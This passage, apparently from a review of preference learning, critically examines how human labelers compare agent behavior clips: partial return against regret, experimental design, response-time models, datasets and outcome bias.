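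The same-start pair is the obvious test of partial return. Unlike the same-end pair, though, it can't distinguish a labeler who judges decisions from one who just glances at the last frame. The tunnel pair isolates the effect of luck. All the full scores agree on the last pair, which makes it useful for measuring the temperature.

Knox and colleagues listed every possible three-step clip on their map and paired them all, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They plotted each pair by how much its two clips differed in partial return and in change of state value, and took many pairs from the region where partial return and regret predict opposite preferences. At each point on the plot, they sampled separately from pairs with the same or different starts, and from pairs that did or didn't finish the episode. Without this separate sampling, a model might appear better only because one kind of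 pair dominated the sample.

Pairs of behaviors chosen because the models disagree about them exaggerate how much the models differ on ordinary comparisons. To also measure how well each model predicts typical comparisons, a researcher needs a second, random sample of pairs.

### How much evidence one answer gives

In the eight-cell corridor with a coin, regret gives clip A a probability of 0.95 and partial return gives it 0.27. If a labeler chooses A, the odds in favor of regret rise by a factor of 0.95/0.27, or 3.5. If the labeler chooses B, they fall by a factor of 0.73/0.05, or about 15. When regret is true, the average gain in log odds per answer is

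0.95 × ln(0.95/0.27) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.73) ≈ 1.1 nats,

where a nat is the unit of natural logarithms. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. Odds of 20 to 1 take ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so about three answers are enough on average. Three choices of A in a row give odds of 44 to 1, but a single B among the three brings the odds back to about even.

Pairs on which the models agree about the winner are far less informative. If the gap between two clips is 3 under regret and 2 under partial return, the models predict that people will choose the winner with probability 0.95 and 0.88, respectively. Each answer then gives about 0.03 nats of evidence, so it takes about 100 answers to reach odds of 20 to 1 between the models.

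These figures assume that the researcher knows the temperature, which in practice nobody does. In the corridor pair, partial return favors clip B at every temperature, so it fits best at a temperature high enough that it predicts almost 0.5. This cuts the evidence to 0.49 nats per answer and doubles the number of answers needed to about six. On the other pair, partial return also predicts 0.95 if its temperature is two thirds instead of 1, so no number of answers on that pair alone can separate the models. To estimate the temperature, the researcher can add a pair on which the models' scores agree, such as the last one in the table. With answers split evenly between the two pairs, separating the models takes about 350 answers in total.

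Pairs of clips with equal partial return are useful for the same reason. The partial return model predicts a choice probability of 0.50 for them at every temperature, so fitting the temperature cannot improve this prediction.

The odds also compare only the models on the list. Twenty to one for regret over partial return is compatible with both being wrong.

A researcher can use the same arithmetic to choose each pair based on the answers so far. Cavagnaro, Myung, Pitt and colleagues proposed this for experiments in cognitive science in *Adaptive Design Optimization* (2010). At each step, the experimenter computes how much each available question is expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is true, asks the question with the largest expected reduction, and updates the probabilities of the models. If regret and partial return start out equally likely, the expected reduction is 0.28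 nats for the corridor pair and 0.008 nats for the pair with 0.95 and 0.88.

Work on robots uses a similar calculation to learn reward weights. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) describes methods that assume a fixed model of the labeler and choose the pair expected to reveal most about the weights. Such a pair can be useless for testing the model itself. Adaptive design also selects only pairs that distinguish between the models the researcher thought of. Choosing some pairs at random can reveal behavior the researcher didn't expect.

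### Changing what the labeler believes, sees or is asked

Even well-chosen pairs of behaviors show only a correlation between people's answers and a score. A stronger test keeps the pairs fixed and changes something that should affect people's answers under one model but not under another.

Marklund and Van Roy simulated a labeler who wrongly thinks that a grid wraps around. An experimenter could do the same with people by telling half the labelers that the edges connect and the other half that they are walls, then showing both groups clips in which the agent never reaches an edge. Partial return predicts the same answers from both groups, while bootstrapped return predicts different answers unless the clips being compared end in the same cell. Regret with false beliefs predicts that the groups can differ even then, because the belief also changes the value of the cells where the clips start.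 In a study with people, Dandekar and colleagues instead changed beliefs about how capable the agent was.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran three other experiments. In the first, some labelers saw the regret or the partial return of each clip on screen, but were not told to use it. In the second, labelers learned to compute one of these scores. The training for partial return included practice pairs with feedback and a warning not to choose a path because it looked promising for later. Labelers then judged 50 pairs without feedback. The third experiment changed only the question, from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making".

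In the training and question experiments, every condition used the same set of pairs. When the researchers dropped someone for inattention, a replacement judged the same pairs. Differences between the pairs therefore can't explain differences between conditions, but differences between people still could, because each condition had only 9 or 10 people.

Interventions like these show what people can do when someone steers them. The control condition, with the neutral question and no extra information, is better evidence of what they do by default.

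### Repeated pairs and triples

Showing a labeler the same pair twice helps estimate how much of a model's error is unavoidable. If the labeler chooses clip A with probability p each time, the two answers will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A reversal rate of 25% therefore implies a p of about 0.85, and if every pair were equally hard, even a perfect model would have a log loss of 0.42. A model with a log loss of 0.57 on such data fails to capture some systematic pattern in the choices. If the reversal rate were 39%, the best possible log loss would be about 0.58, so the same model would have no systematic error left to explain.

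Repeated comparisons should be far apart so that people don't just remember their earlier answer. The clips should also swap sides, because otherwise a labeler who always chooses the left clip would look perfectly consistent.

To look for cycles, the experimenter asks each labeler about all three pairs in a triple. Two of the eight possible answer patterns are cyclic, so someone who guesses produces a cycle a quarter of the time, and one pass through a triple is weak evidence. Repeated answers from the same person can show whether the cycle is stable. Triples chosen at random will rarely be near the thresholds that produce stable cycles, so the experimenter has to build them around a specific shortcut.

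### Fitting the models and checking that they can be recovered

Each model should get its own temperature, for the reasons above, and be tested on answers that weren't used to fit it. Knox and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, fitting the scale on nine tenths of the answers and testing on the rest. A stricter test holds out all the answers from some labelers. If the same person's answers appear on both sides of the split, a flexible model can fit that person's habits and predict the test answers well without describing a general rule. This risk is small for a model with one free parameter but large for a shortcut model with its own order of features and several thresholds.

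Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also count how often labelers choose the clip with the better score. This check doesn't involve the choice rule, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a score does better on log loss but worse on this count, its advantage on log loss may come from the shape of the choice rule's error curve.

Before collecting data, the researcher should also simulate labelers who follow each model exactly, run the planned analysis on their answers and count how often it picks the right model. For the pair with predictions of 0.95 and 0.88, these rates can be calculated without simulation. With 100 answers and a known temperature, regret fits better in 94% of experiments when regret is true, and partial return fits better in 86% when partial return is true. But when regret is true, the odds in its favor reach 20 to 1 in only 44% of experiments, so a researcher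 who plans for the average requirement of about 100 answers would fall short more often than not.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) crosses models in this way. Its simulated labelers judge uncertain outcomes either by their average value or by prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and respond nonlinearly to gains and losses. Two learners, one for each assumption, then try to recover the reward, and each does better on answers from the labeler it assumes. Knox and colleagues also simulated their models, but each learner was given only answers generated by the model it assumed. Their simulation therefore shows how informative the answers are when the assumption is right, but not whether the analysis could detect a wrong assumption.

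Simulations should also include imperfect labelers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) draws on five types from an existing benchmark: labelers who follow a score with some randomness, give more weight to the end of a clip, make occasional mistakes, skip pairs, or call close pairs equal. If a labeler who adds up rewards but overweights the last moments is regularly mistaken for one who judges by bootstrapped return, the planned pairs don't separate the two models well enough.

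### Response times as a second measurement

A choice shows which clip won, and the time it took is a clue to how close the contest was. The standard account of this is the drift-diffusion model. The labeler accumulates noisy evidence, starting from zero. On average it moves toward the better clip at a rate r, the gap between the scores, and random noise pushes it both ways. When the total reaches a boundary at +a the labeler chooses A, and at −a the labeler chooses B. A cautious labeler has a large a. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use two standard results:

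P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

average time = a × tanh(ar) / r, or a² when r is zero.

The choice formula is the logistic rule with a temperature of 1/(2a), so the model makes the same predictions about choices as the noisy-rational account and also predicts response times.

Response times help most when choices provide little information. With a = 1, doubling the gap from 3 to 6 lowers the error rate from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 160,000, a difference no ordinary experiment could detect. But it also halves the average response time, from 0.33 to 0.17.

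Response times also help estimate the unknown temperature. A labeler with a gap of 1.5 and a boundary of 1 chooses A 95% of the time. A more cautious labeler with a gap of 0.75 and a boundary of 2 does too, but takes four times as long.

Response times can help separate scores because different scores predict different slow pairs. For a labeler who adds up rewards, two clips with equal partial return should be among the slowest pairs to compare. If the clips' regrets differ by 4 and the temperature is 1, a labeler who compares regrets should need only about half as long as for two clips with equal regret. Under take-the-best, time should depend on how many cues the labeler has to check, so a pair that the first cue settles should be quick even when the weighted sums are almost equal.

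**Inference without an error curve.** Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, prove a result that doesn't require the drift-diffusion model. Suppose a person's momentary impression favors A by 1 on 60% of occasions and favors B by 3 on the other 40%. The person usually chooses A, although on average the impression favors B by 0.6. Choices alone can't rule this out unless the researcher assumes something about the noise, such as symmetry. Response times can, if stronger impressions lead to faster answers and the relation is the same for both options. The theorem says that A has the higher average if, for every time t,

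P(chose A within time t) ≥ P(chose B within time t),

with a strict inequality for some t. Every cutoff in time corresponds to a cutoff in strength, so the condition means that impressions at least that strong favor A at least as often as B, whatever the cutoff. Adding up over all cutoffs gives a positive average. In the example, the choices of B come first, so the condition fails and the theorem gives no verdict. The result concerns only which option is better, and checking it takes many answers to the same pair.

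**Learning a reward from choices and times.** Sawarni and colleagues use the fact that, when a = 1, the gap r equals the average of Y divided by the average time, where Y is +1 for a choice of A and −1 for B. Most datasets have only one answer per pair, so the averages have to come from a model, and errors in the time model would distort the reward. They construct a loss function in which small errors in the time model cancel to a first approximation. For linear rewards, they prove that the error of a choice-only method can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. Their method assumes one reward function for everyone and treats the boundary and the time spent reading or watching as known, though they show that modest errors in the reading or watching time do little harm. The experiments use randomly generated queries and a collection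 of AI-generated images. Both the choices and the times are simulated from the drift-diffusion model, so the experiments test the mathematics but not whether the model describes how people choose.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) presents a method that needs only a family of models that contains the true ratio of average choice to average time. The method was tested on people who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. After being fitted to 100 choices per person, the drift-diffusion version predicted the other 40 with an average error rate of 6%, better than a rival model or a fit to choices alone. It also implied that people were more patient. About 95% of the observed response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, which suggests that the predicted spread was too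 wide.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) allow each anonymous labeler to have a different gap. If 60% of labelers favor A by 1.5, 40% favor B by 3, and a = 1, labelers choose A 57% of the time, even though the average gap favors B by 0.3. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together recover the average gap, even with one answer per person and an unknown boundary. On 13,793 real choices from 98 people, their estimate was closer to the average of the individual preferences than a choice-only estimate was, with a cosine similarity of about 0.998 compared with 0.993 to 0.994.

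The crucial assumption is that all labelers share the same boundary. If they don't, a careless labeler who answers quickly would look like one with strong preferences. The boundary estimate also relies heavily on the fastest answers, which in real data are likely to include accidental clicks.

**Using only the order of the times.** Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make the weakest assumption about the link between time and preference strength: within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one labeler, faster answers tend to mean stronger preferences. Their method ranks the comparisons in each group by speed and fits rewards whose gaps follow the same order. With simulated times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a method that used only choices. With real times from MultiPref, a language-model dataset, it did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect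 this is because labelers also had to rate and justify their preferences, which took time unrelated to the choice. Agreement among the four labelers of each pair was a better guide to strength.

An experiment with clips should start timing when both clips have finished, or at least record how long the labeler watched, and should ask for nothing else until the labeler has chosen. It should also test the drift-diffusion model before relying on it. Echenique and colleagues (2025) describe a test by Fudenberg and three co-authors that estimates the drift and boundary from the data, then checks whether they predict the observed distribution of response times.

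### Public datasets

No dataset in the table combines a known reward, random outcomes, repeated answers and clean response times. The delivery data can separate regret from partial return but have no random outcomes. They contain 1,812 answers on 1,245 different pairs, so most pairs have only one answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added random outcomes in a single experiment with random tunnels. They assume that both clips in a pair start in the same state, so it is impossible to test whether labelers take the starting state into account.

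Two datasets cover simulated robots. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets the reward for a step depend on earlier steps, and its labels came from people familiar with the tasks. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected a much larger set of labels from crowdworkers. The benchmarks have built-in rewards, but the labelers didn't learn them as exact numbers, so a poor fit could mean that the score is wrong or that people wanted something other than what the built-in rewards measure. Computing regret also requires an estimate of optimal behavior, which is much harder to get for a walking robot than for a van on a grid.

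Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected the choices13k dataset, which has about 13,000 choices between gambles, for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. It suits tests of choice rules and attitudes to risk, though its options are gambles with stated prizes instead of clips. People answered each problem several times, but the public file pools the answers, so you can't use it to tell whether one person reversed a choice. Both papers by Echenique and colleagues take their payment choices from Amasino, Sullivan and colleagues (2019).

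| Dataset | Known reward | Shared start states | Luck | Repeats | Response times | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery data, Knox and colleagues | Yes, taught | In some pairs | No | Few | Not reported | Partial return against regret; the weight on start and end states |
| Intervention data, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Yes, taught | Yes | In one experiment | Same pairs across most conditions, different people | Not reported | Effects of the question, training and displayed scores; decisions against outcomes |
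| *Preference Transformer* labels | Built in, not taught exactly | Not by design | Little | Not by design | No | Whether rewards depend on earlier steps |
| *Uni-RLHF* | Built in, not taught exactly | Not by design | Little | Not by design | No | The same, with many more labelers and tasks |
| choices13k | Stated prizes | Does not apply | Yes, usually with stated odds | Yes, but pooled | No | Choice rules and responses to risk |
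| Payment choices, Amasino and colleagues | Stated amounts and delays | Does not apply | No | Many related choices per person | Yes | Drift-diffusion models and discounting |
| MultiPref, as described by Kaufmann and colleagues | No | Yes, same prompt | Does not apply | Four labels per pair | Yes, but mixed with other tasks | Disagreement between labelers; stated strength of preference |

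## Evidence on whether people judge outcomes, decisions or prospects

Three studies have tested these scores on people. Knox and colleagues taught labelers a reward function and compared how well different scores predicted the labelers' choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get labelers to switch from one score to another, and Dandekar and colleagues changed what labelers believed about the agent. W. Bradley Knox is an author of all three papers and several of his coauthors are on two, so the studies are less independent than three papers usually are.

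### Predicting choices in the delivery task

Knox and colleagues chose the pairs of delivery clips for their 2022 study in two stages. The first stage favored pairs for which partial return and regret predict different preferences, and it produced 1,437 answers. Partial return did so badly when used to learn a reward function from these answers that the researchers collected 375 more, solely to improve its chances of doing well.

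The second stage used two kinds of pair. In one kind, the episode ends in only one of the two clips. In the other, both clips show the same finish, but one starts a step or two later, so the van arrives sooner and then does nothing. If a system assumes partial return, these pairs help it infer whether an extra step is good or bad.

They also affect the comparison between the scores. Suppose the van drives equally well in two clips. In one, it delivers its package on the last step, for a total of 48. In the other, it hasn't arrived yet, and its total is −3. Partial return strongly favors the delivery, while regret predicts a tie because neither clip contains a mistake. If people like to see the package arrive, their choices on such pairs will fit partial return better. The published losses pool both stages, so the second stage may have narrowed a gap that the first stage had widened.

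Besides the two main scores, Knox and colleagues fitted a model with free weights on the partial return, the value of the first state and the value of the last state.

| Model | Weights on first state, partial return, last state | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | None | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0, 1, 0 | 0.620 |
| Negative of regret | −1, 1, 1 | 0.573 |
| Fitted weights | −0.53, 1, 0.94 | 0.548 |

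The fitted model's loss is 0.145 lower than a coin flip's. The regret model achieves 83% of that improvement and the partial return model 50%. Knox and colleagues also gave each model a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but this didn't lower any model's loss.

Knox and colleagues also ran a second analysis that doesn't depend on the logistic rule. They looked separately at pairs in which the first clip's partial return was exactly 1 lower than the second's and pairs in which it was exactly 2 lower. Within each set, someone who just adds up rewards should ignore whether the van ended up in a better position than it started in. But people tended to choose the clip with the larger gain in state value (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). This is fairly direct evidence that people consider something besides the rewards in the clip.

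Regret's log loss is 0.047 nats per answer lower than partial return's. Over 1,812 answers, this adds up to about 85 nats, or odds of roughly 10³⁷ to 1 in favor of regret. Those odds are unreliable because they treat the answers as independent, when they came from only 50 people, about 36 answers each. The total would still be 85 if 17 people contributed 5 nats each and the other 33 contributed nothing on balance. A new sample with fewer people like those 17 might then give a much weaker result.

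A standard rough correction for clustering divides the evidence by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. If ρ were 0.1, the divisor would be about 4.5 and the evidence would fall to about 19 nats. Odds of e¹⁹ to 1 are still overwhelming, so clustering probably doesn't reverse the result, but it makes the precise odds meaningless.

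The same arithmetic also counts against regret, which the fitted weights beat by 0.025 nats per answer, or 45 nats in total before any correction. Knox and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting, and the fitted model has only three parameters, so this difference seems real too. Regret describes these people's choices better than the other simple score does, but not exactly.

Regret fails to match the labelers mainly on the starting state, which they weighted about half as much as regret does. This puts them about midway between regret and a bootstrapped return with accurate estimates, which gives the starting state no weight. In the corridor example, clip A approaches the goal, while clip D starts next to the goal and backs away. Regret predicts that people choose clip A with probability 0.98, and bootstrapped return predicts 0.5. The unscaled fitted weights would give about 0.67 if they carried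 over to the corridor.

A weight of one half has at least three possible explanations. All labelers might partly account for where a clip starts, or some might fully account for it while others ignore it. Labelers might also judge state values inaccurately, which would shrink the estimated weight. Inaccuracy alone doesn't easily explain the results, because the last state has nearly full weight. However, the last state's value is easier to judge when the episode has just ended.

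Knox and colleagues kept only 50 of 143 people, which limits who the result describes. They chose the quiz's pass mark, 4.5 out of 7, after looking at a histogram of the scores. People who learn the rules this well may also be better than average at seeing where a route leads, which would favor the regret model. The study also taught participants the rewards. Labelers who have just spent several minutes trying to maximize a van's profit have practiced looking ahead, and may judge clips differently from people with their own opinions about a robot's backflip.

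The study is strong evidence that people consider more than the rewards in the clip. But the task involved no chance, so the study can't show whether they judge the driver's decisions or the van's prospects.

### Moving people toward a chosen score

The April 2026 version of the paper by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reports five experiments, each with a control group. The table gives the share of answers that agree with the target score, meaning the labeler chose the clip the score ranks higher. The last column gives the result of a test of whether the target score's log loss was lower in the treated group than in the control group.

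| What changed | Target score | People, treated and control | Agreement, control | Agreement, treated | Test on log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown on screen | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | p < 0.01 |
| Score shown on screen | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | p < 0.01 |
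| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | p < 0.01 |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Not significant |
| Question only | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | p < 0.05 |
| Question only | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | p = 0.69 |
| Question only, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | p = 0.88 |
| Question only, random tunnels | Regret | 10 and 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | p = 0.41 |

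In the first experiment, agreement with the score rose by 20 to 27 percentage points when people were shown it. However, the groups didn't judge the same mix of pairs. A second round of data collection, with pairs in which one clip ends early, supplied 46% of the answers in the partial return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. If those pairs are easier to predict, some of the increase comes from the different mix of pairs. The researchers also lost the records of the people they excluded, so nobody can check whether exclusion rates differed between groups.

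Everyone in this experiment saw regret figures while practicing, so even the control group had some exposure to them. The control group may also not be a new sample. It has 1,793 answers from 50 people, 42 in the first round and 8 in the second, which is very close to the 1,812 answers from 50 people in the 2022 study. The paper does not say whether the two samples overlap.

The second experiment has a cleaner design because every group judged the same 500 pairs. The trained groups also got a different question. One group had to say which path had the highest "score so far", and the other had to say which had the highest "biggest possible final score".

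The second phrase means the rewards in the clip plus the best total still available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could use it to teach regret because nothing in the game was random and both clips in a pair started in the same state, so it ranks the clips in the same order as regret does. But these labelers learned to forecast, so the experiment shows that people can learn to judge prospects and gives little evidence on whether they can learn to judge decisions as such.

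The researchers' tests treat each answer as a separate observation, with up to 500 per group, but each group had only 10 people. If people typically differ by 10 percentage points in how often they agree with a score, the difference between two groups of 10 has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 22-point effect of partial return training would then be nearly five standard errors, and the 7-point effect of regret training about one and a half. The first effect is convincing, but the second could easily be due to who happened to be in each group. The researchers also excluded people unevenly, dropping 9 of 19 from each of the control and partial return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group.

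The third experiment repeated the training in the delivery game, then taught all participants a space game with different rewards and collected their choices there. The rewards were -5 per move (-15 in an asteroid field), +3 for a gold nugget and -100 for the worst ending. Training in partial return carried over strongly to choices in the space game, while training in regret made no difference to them.

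Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the result to fatigue. On seven-point scales, people trained in regret reported more difficulty staying focused (2.4 against 1.2) and rated themselves worse at working out their score (4.6 against 6.0), but they agreed more with what they had been taught (6.6 against 4.8). All three differences were significant. The first two did not appear in the experiment that used a single game.

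The researchers also point out that the control group in the space game already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. This seems at least as important as fatigue. In the experiments without chance, no group that had been shown or taught regret got above 76%. That may be close to the limit for people who have to estimate the best route by eye. Adding up visible prices is easy, and people who did that reached 86%.

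One experiment changed only the question people were asked. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" raised agreement with partial return by 10 points, but asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no detectable effect on agreement with regret. The authors chose both wordings by voting among themselves, and other wordings might do better. The experiment also dropped 33 of its 60 participants.

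Some of these effects may come from people taking greater care rather than using a different score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider whether their interventions just taught people the prices better. They argue that the same group would then have the lowest loss under both scores, which didn't happen in the experiments without chance. Better understanding therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still be part of it. After training in regret, people's choices fit partial return slightly better than the control group's did, which is hard to explain if the training only moved them toward regret.

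### What the control groups do by default

The control groups are better evidence than the treated groups of how people compare behaviors when nobody steers them. In all four experiments without chance, the control groups' choices agreed with the regret model more often than with the partial return model. The gap was 7 points in the first experiment and 13 to 15 points in the other three.

This partially replicates the 2022 result. Even if the first control group reuses the older data, the other three add 29 people recruited through a different website, and one of those groups judged a different game. These three groups had also practiced with a running total of the score on screen, which should have nudged them toward partial return if it had any effect. The survey answers are consistent with this result. In both training experiments, people taught the forward-looking score agreed more than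 the others with the researchers' statement that the better path is always the one with the higher taught score.

In the later experiments, though, both clips in a pair always started in the same state. When the starting state is the same and chance plays no part, regret, change in expected return and an accurate bootstrapped return all rank the clips identically. A labeler who looks only at how close the van is to its destination in the last frame would often give the same answers too. So these control groups confirm that people care where a clip leads, but they can't confirm the most distinctive finding of 2022, the half-weight on the starting state.

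### Better conformity and better learned rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also checked whether the interventions improved the reward functions learned from people's answers. They split each set of answers into equal parts, learned a reward function from each part using the target score, and worked out the best policy for each reward function. They counted how often these policies achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving.

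Showing either score on screen increased this rate at almost every dataset size. Changing the question had the same effect in the game without chance, even for regret, where it had barely changed people's choices. Training people in regret helped in both games. Training them in partial return helped in the space game but failed in the delivery game, where the learned rewards were poor even though the training had produced one of the largest shifts in choices.

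The researchers traced that failure to the added constant, which partial return couldn't detect because too few of the random clips in this experiment ended early in the right way. They then added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reaches the destination early, and labeled them using the partial return model. The learned policies improved for all three groups.

These results are useful to anyone building such a system, but they are weak evidence about psychology. Learned rewards improved where people's choices hadn't detectably changed, but stayed poor where choices had changed a lot. The comparisons also rely on judging plotted curves by eye, without a statistical test.

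### Decisions and luck in the tunnel experiment

The fifth experiment added the random tunnels, so it is the only one of the five in which regret and change in expected return can conflict. Entering a tunnel is a good gamble far from the destination and a bad one close to it.

The scores can differ for the same move. Suppose the van is at a point worth 38 under the best policy. A nearby tunnel leads with equal chances to exits worth 47, 35 and 29, after counting the cost of the move. The average is 37, so entering is a small mistake with a regret of 1, wherever the van comes out. But the change in expected return ranges from −9 at the worst exit to +9 at the best.

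The control and regret groups got the same questions as in the previous experiment. The researchers asked the third group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to both the rewards in the clip and where it ends.

Neither new question made people's choices fit its intended model significantly better. For the regret question, the two measures gave conflicting results. Log loss was slightly lower, which indicates a better fit, but agreement fell from 65.9% to 61.2%. The only significant effect was unintended. The question aimed at change in expected return made people's choices fit regret better than the control group's did. The main text reports p < 0.05 for this effect, while an appendix reports p < 0.01.

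This is not good evidence that people judge decisions, because the group that got the "start with" question had the lowest log loss under both scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say to expect this pattern when a group understands the task better. With 10 people per group, three or four unusually careful labelers could produce it. The wording is also ambiguous, since "Which path do you prefer to start with?" might sound like a request to choose a first move, which is a question about decisions.

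The control group's answers don't settle the question either. They matched change in expected return 67.8% of the time and regret 65.9% of the time, a difference of fewer than ten answers out of at most 500. These percentages cover all pairs, but the two scores differ only on pairs in which a van enters a tunnel, so including the other pairs makes any difference look smaller. Reanalyzing only the tunnel pairs would be more informative.

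There is good evidence that people judge a clip by more than the rewards in it, but almost no evidence from this kind of task on whether they credit an agent for luck.

### Outcome bias

Psychologists have studied this question for much longer using written stories. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey described decisions made under uncertainty, such as a surgeon's choice to perform a risky operation, and asked people to rate the quality of the thinking behind them. People were told the odds the surgeon had known, but they still rated the thinking as better when the patient survived than when the patient died. Most of those who were asked said the outcome shouldn't affect their rating. In money gambles, people also rated a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly.

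Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, replicated the first experiment in a preregistered online study of several hundred people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect was larger than in the original and appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

This is bad news for the idea that a labeler who has been asked about decision quality will report regret. It also suggests that decisions and outcomes may be the wrong alternatives to test against each other. Change in expected return equals the negative of regret plus luck, so a natural compromise is

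score = −regret + w × luck,

where w is 0 for someone who judges only decisions and 1 for someone who gives full credit for luck. People with an outcome bias have a w somewhere above 0. In the tunnel example, the best exit involves luck of +10, so any w above 0.1 is enough to make the small mistake look like a good move. A modest bias can therefore reverse a choice whenever luck is large compared with the mistake. If w is typically around one half, neither pure score would fit much better than the other, which is roughly what the tunnel control group shows (although ten people on mostly uninformative pairs could show almost anything).

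People reading the surgeon stories rated single decisions and were told the odds, whereas people watching clips compare two behaviors and have to estimate the odds. Someone who doesn't know how often a tunnel leads somewhere useful can reasonably treat where the van comes out as evidence about those odds, so some apparent outcome bias in clips would be ordinary inference. To measure w, an experimenter would need to teach labelers the odds and check that they remember them.

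### Beliefs about the driver

Dandekar and colleagues tested a different kind of prospect, how well the agent itself will drive. They recorded clips in a driving simulator and randomly divided people into three groups. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and overtaking a slower car. Another first watched a video of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. The third saw no video. The first two groups also had to write down which skills the car should learn.

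Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, the car drove the same route legally for the same length of time, but one clip showed faster driving that left less room for error. In one pair, the car either stayed behind a slow driver on a bridge or overtook and got farther. People also rated their confidence in each choice.

Of the 259 people recruited, 146 passed the attention checks. To pass, they had to strongly prefer normal driving to a crash and to running a red light, with extreme confidence in both answers. The researchers then randomly dropped four people from each of the two larger groups, leaving 46 per group. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extreme confidence, and then compared these averages between groups.

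The groups differed overall (p = 0.033). People who had watched the crash chose the cautious clips more than people who had watched the competent car (p = 0.015 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call small. Ignoring ties, this means that a randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the competent group about 66% of the time. The group without a video did not differ significantly from the crash group (p = 0.23) or the competent group (p = 0.85). The p-values imply that it fell between them, somewhat closer to the competent group.

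Keeping only high-confidence answers is a weakness because people watched the video before rating their confidence, and it may have affected their ratings. Suppose everyone in both groups prefers the cautious clip in 8 pairs and the fast clip in 7. People who watched a crash might be extremely confident about 6 of their cautious choices and 2 of their fast ones, while people who watched the competent car might be extremely confident about 4 of each. The filtered answers would then be 75% cautious in the first group and 50% in the second, even though both groups had the same preferences. Dandekar and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that low confidence on such websites often reflects inattention. They may be right, but an analysis of all the answers would show how much the result depends on the filter.

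Randomly removing eight people to equalize the groups was also unnecessary, since the test works with unequal groups. This probably matters less, but the overall p-value is large enough that the choice of whom to remove could have made a difference.

Their conclusion also depends on the video having worked by changing beliefs about this particular car. As evidence, they had the language model GPT-4 rate the car's safety from what people wrote about the skills it should learn, and the ratings were lower in the crash group. But seeing a crash might make people more nervous about driving in general, which would lead them to mention safety more often and prefer cautious clips, whatever they thought of the car. More people in the crash group than in any other said they wouldn't ride in a self-driving car, which fits either explanation. A video of a different car crashing would be a useful control.

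If the effect is what it appears to be, it counts against both partial return and regret, since neither depends on how capable the labeler thinks the agent is. It's less clear that it supports the belief-based formula. When each action has only one possible result, that formula reduces to the reward in the clip plus the change in value from the first state to the last, for the agent the labeler expects. An overtake that ends with the car safely back in its lane therefore shouldn't count against the clip, however clumsy the labeler thinks the car is. A person who thinks "this car would crash if it tried that again" is reasoning about a repetition of the clip, but the formula covers only what comes after it. The formula could still be right, because clips in some of the pairs may have ended in riskier positions and traffic is never entirely predictable, but the experiment tested only the direction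 of the effect.

### Labelers as teachers

An earlier paper, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017), provides similar evidence. People trained a virtual dog with rewards and punishments, and they responded more positively to a mediocre path if the dog had been doing worse and more negatively if it had been doing better. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better a behavior is than what the learner would usually do under its current policy.

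This evidence is independent of the three studies above, but only part of it applies to comparisons. If two clips start in the same state, the learner's usual performance from that state is the same for both and cancels out. The learner's current ability can then affect the choice only through what the labeler expects to happen after each clip. If the starting states differ, usual performance doesn't cancel out, and a labeler might prefer a weak agent's modest progress to a slip by an agent that was already close to the goal.

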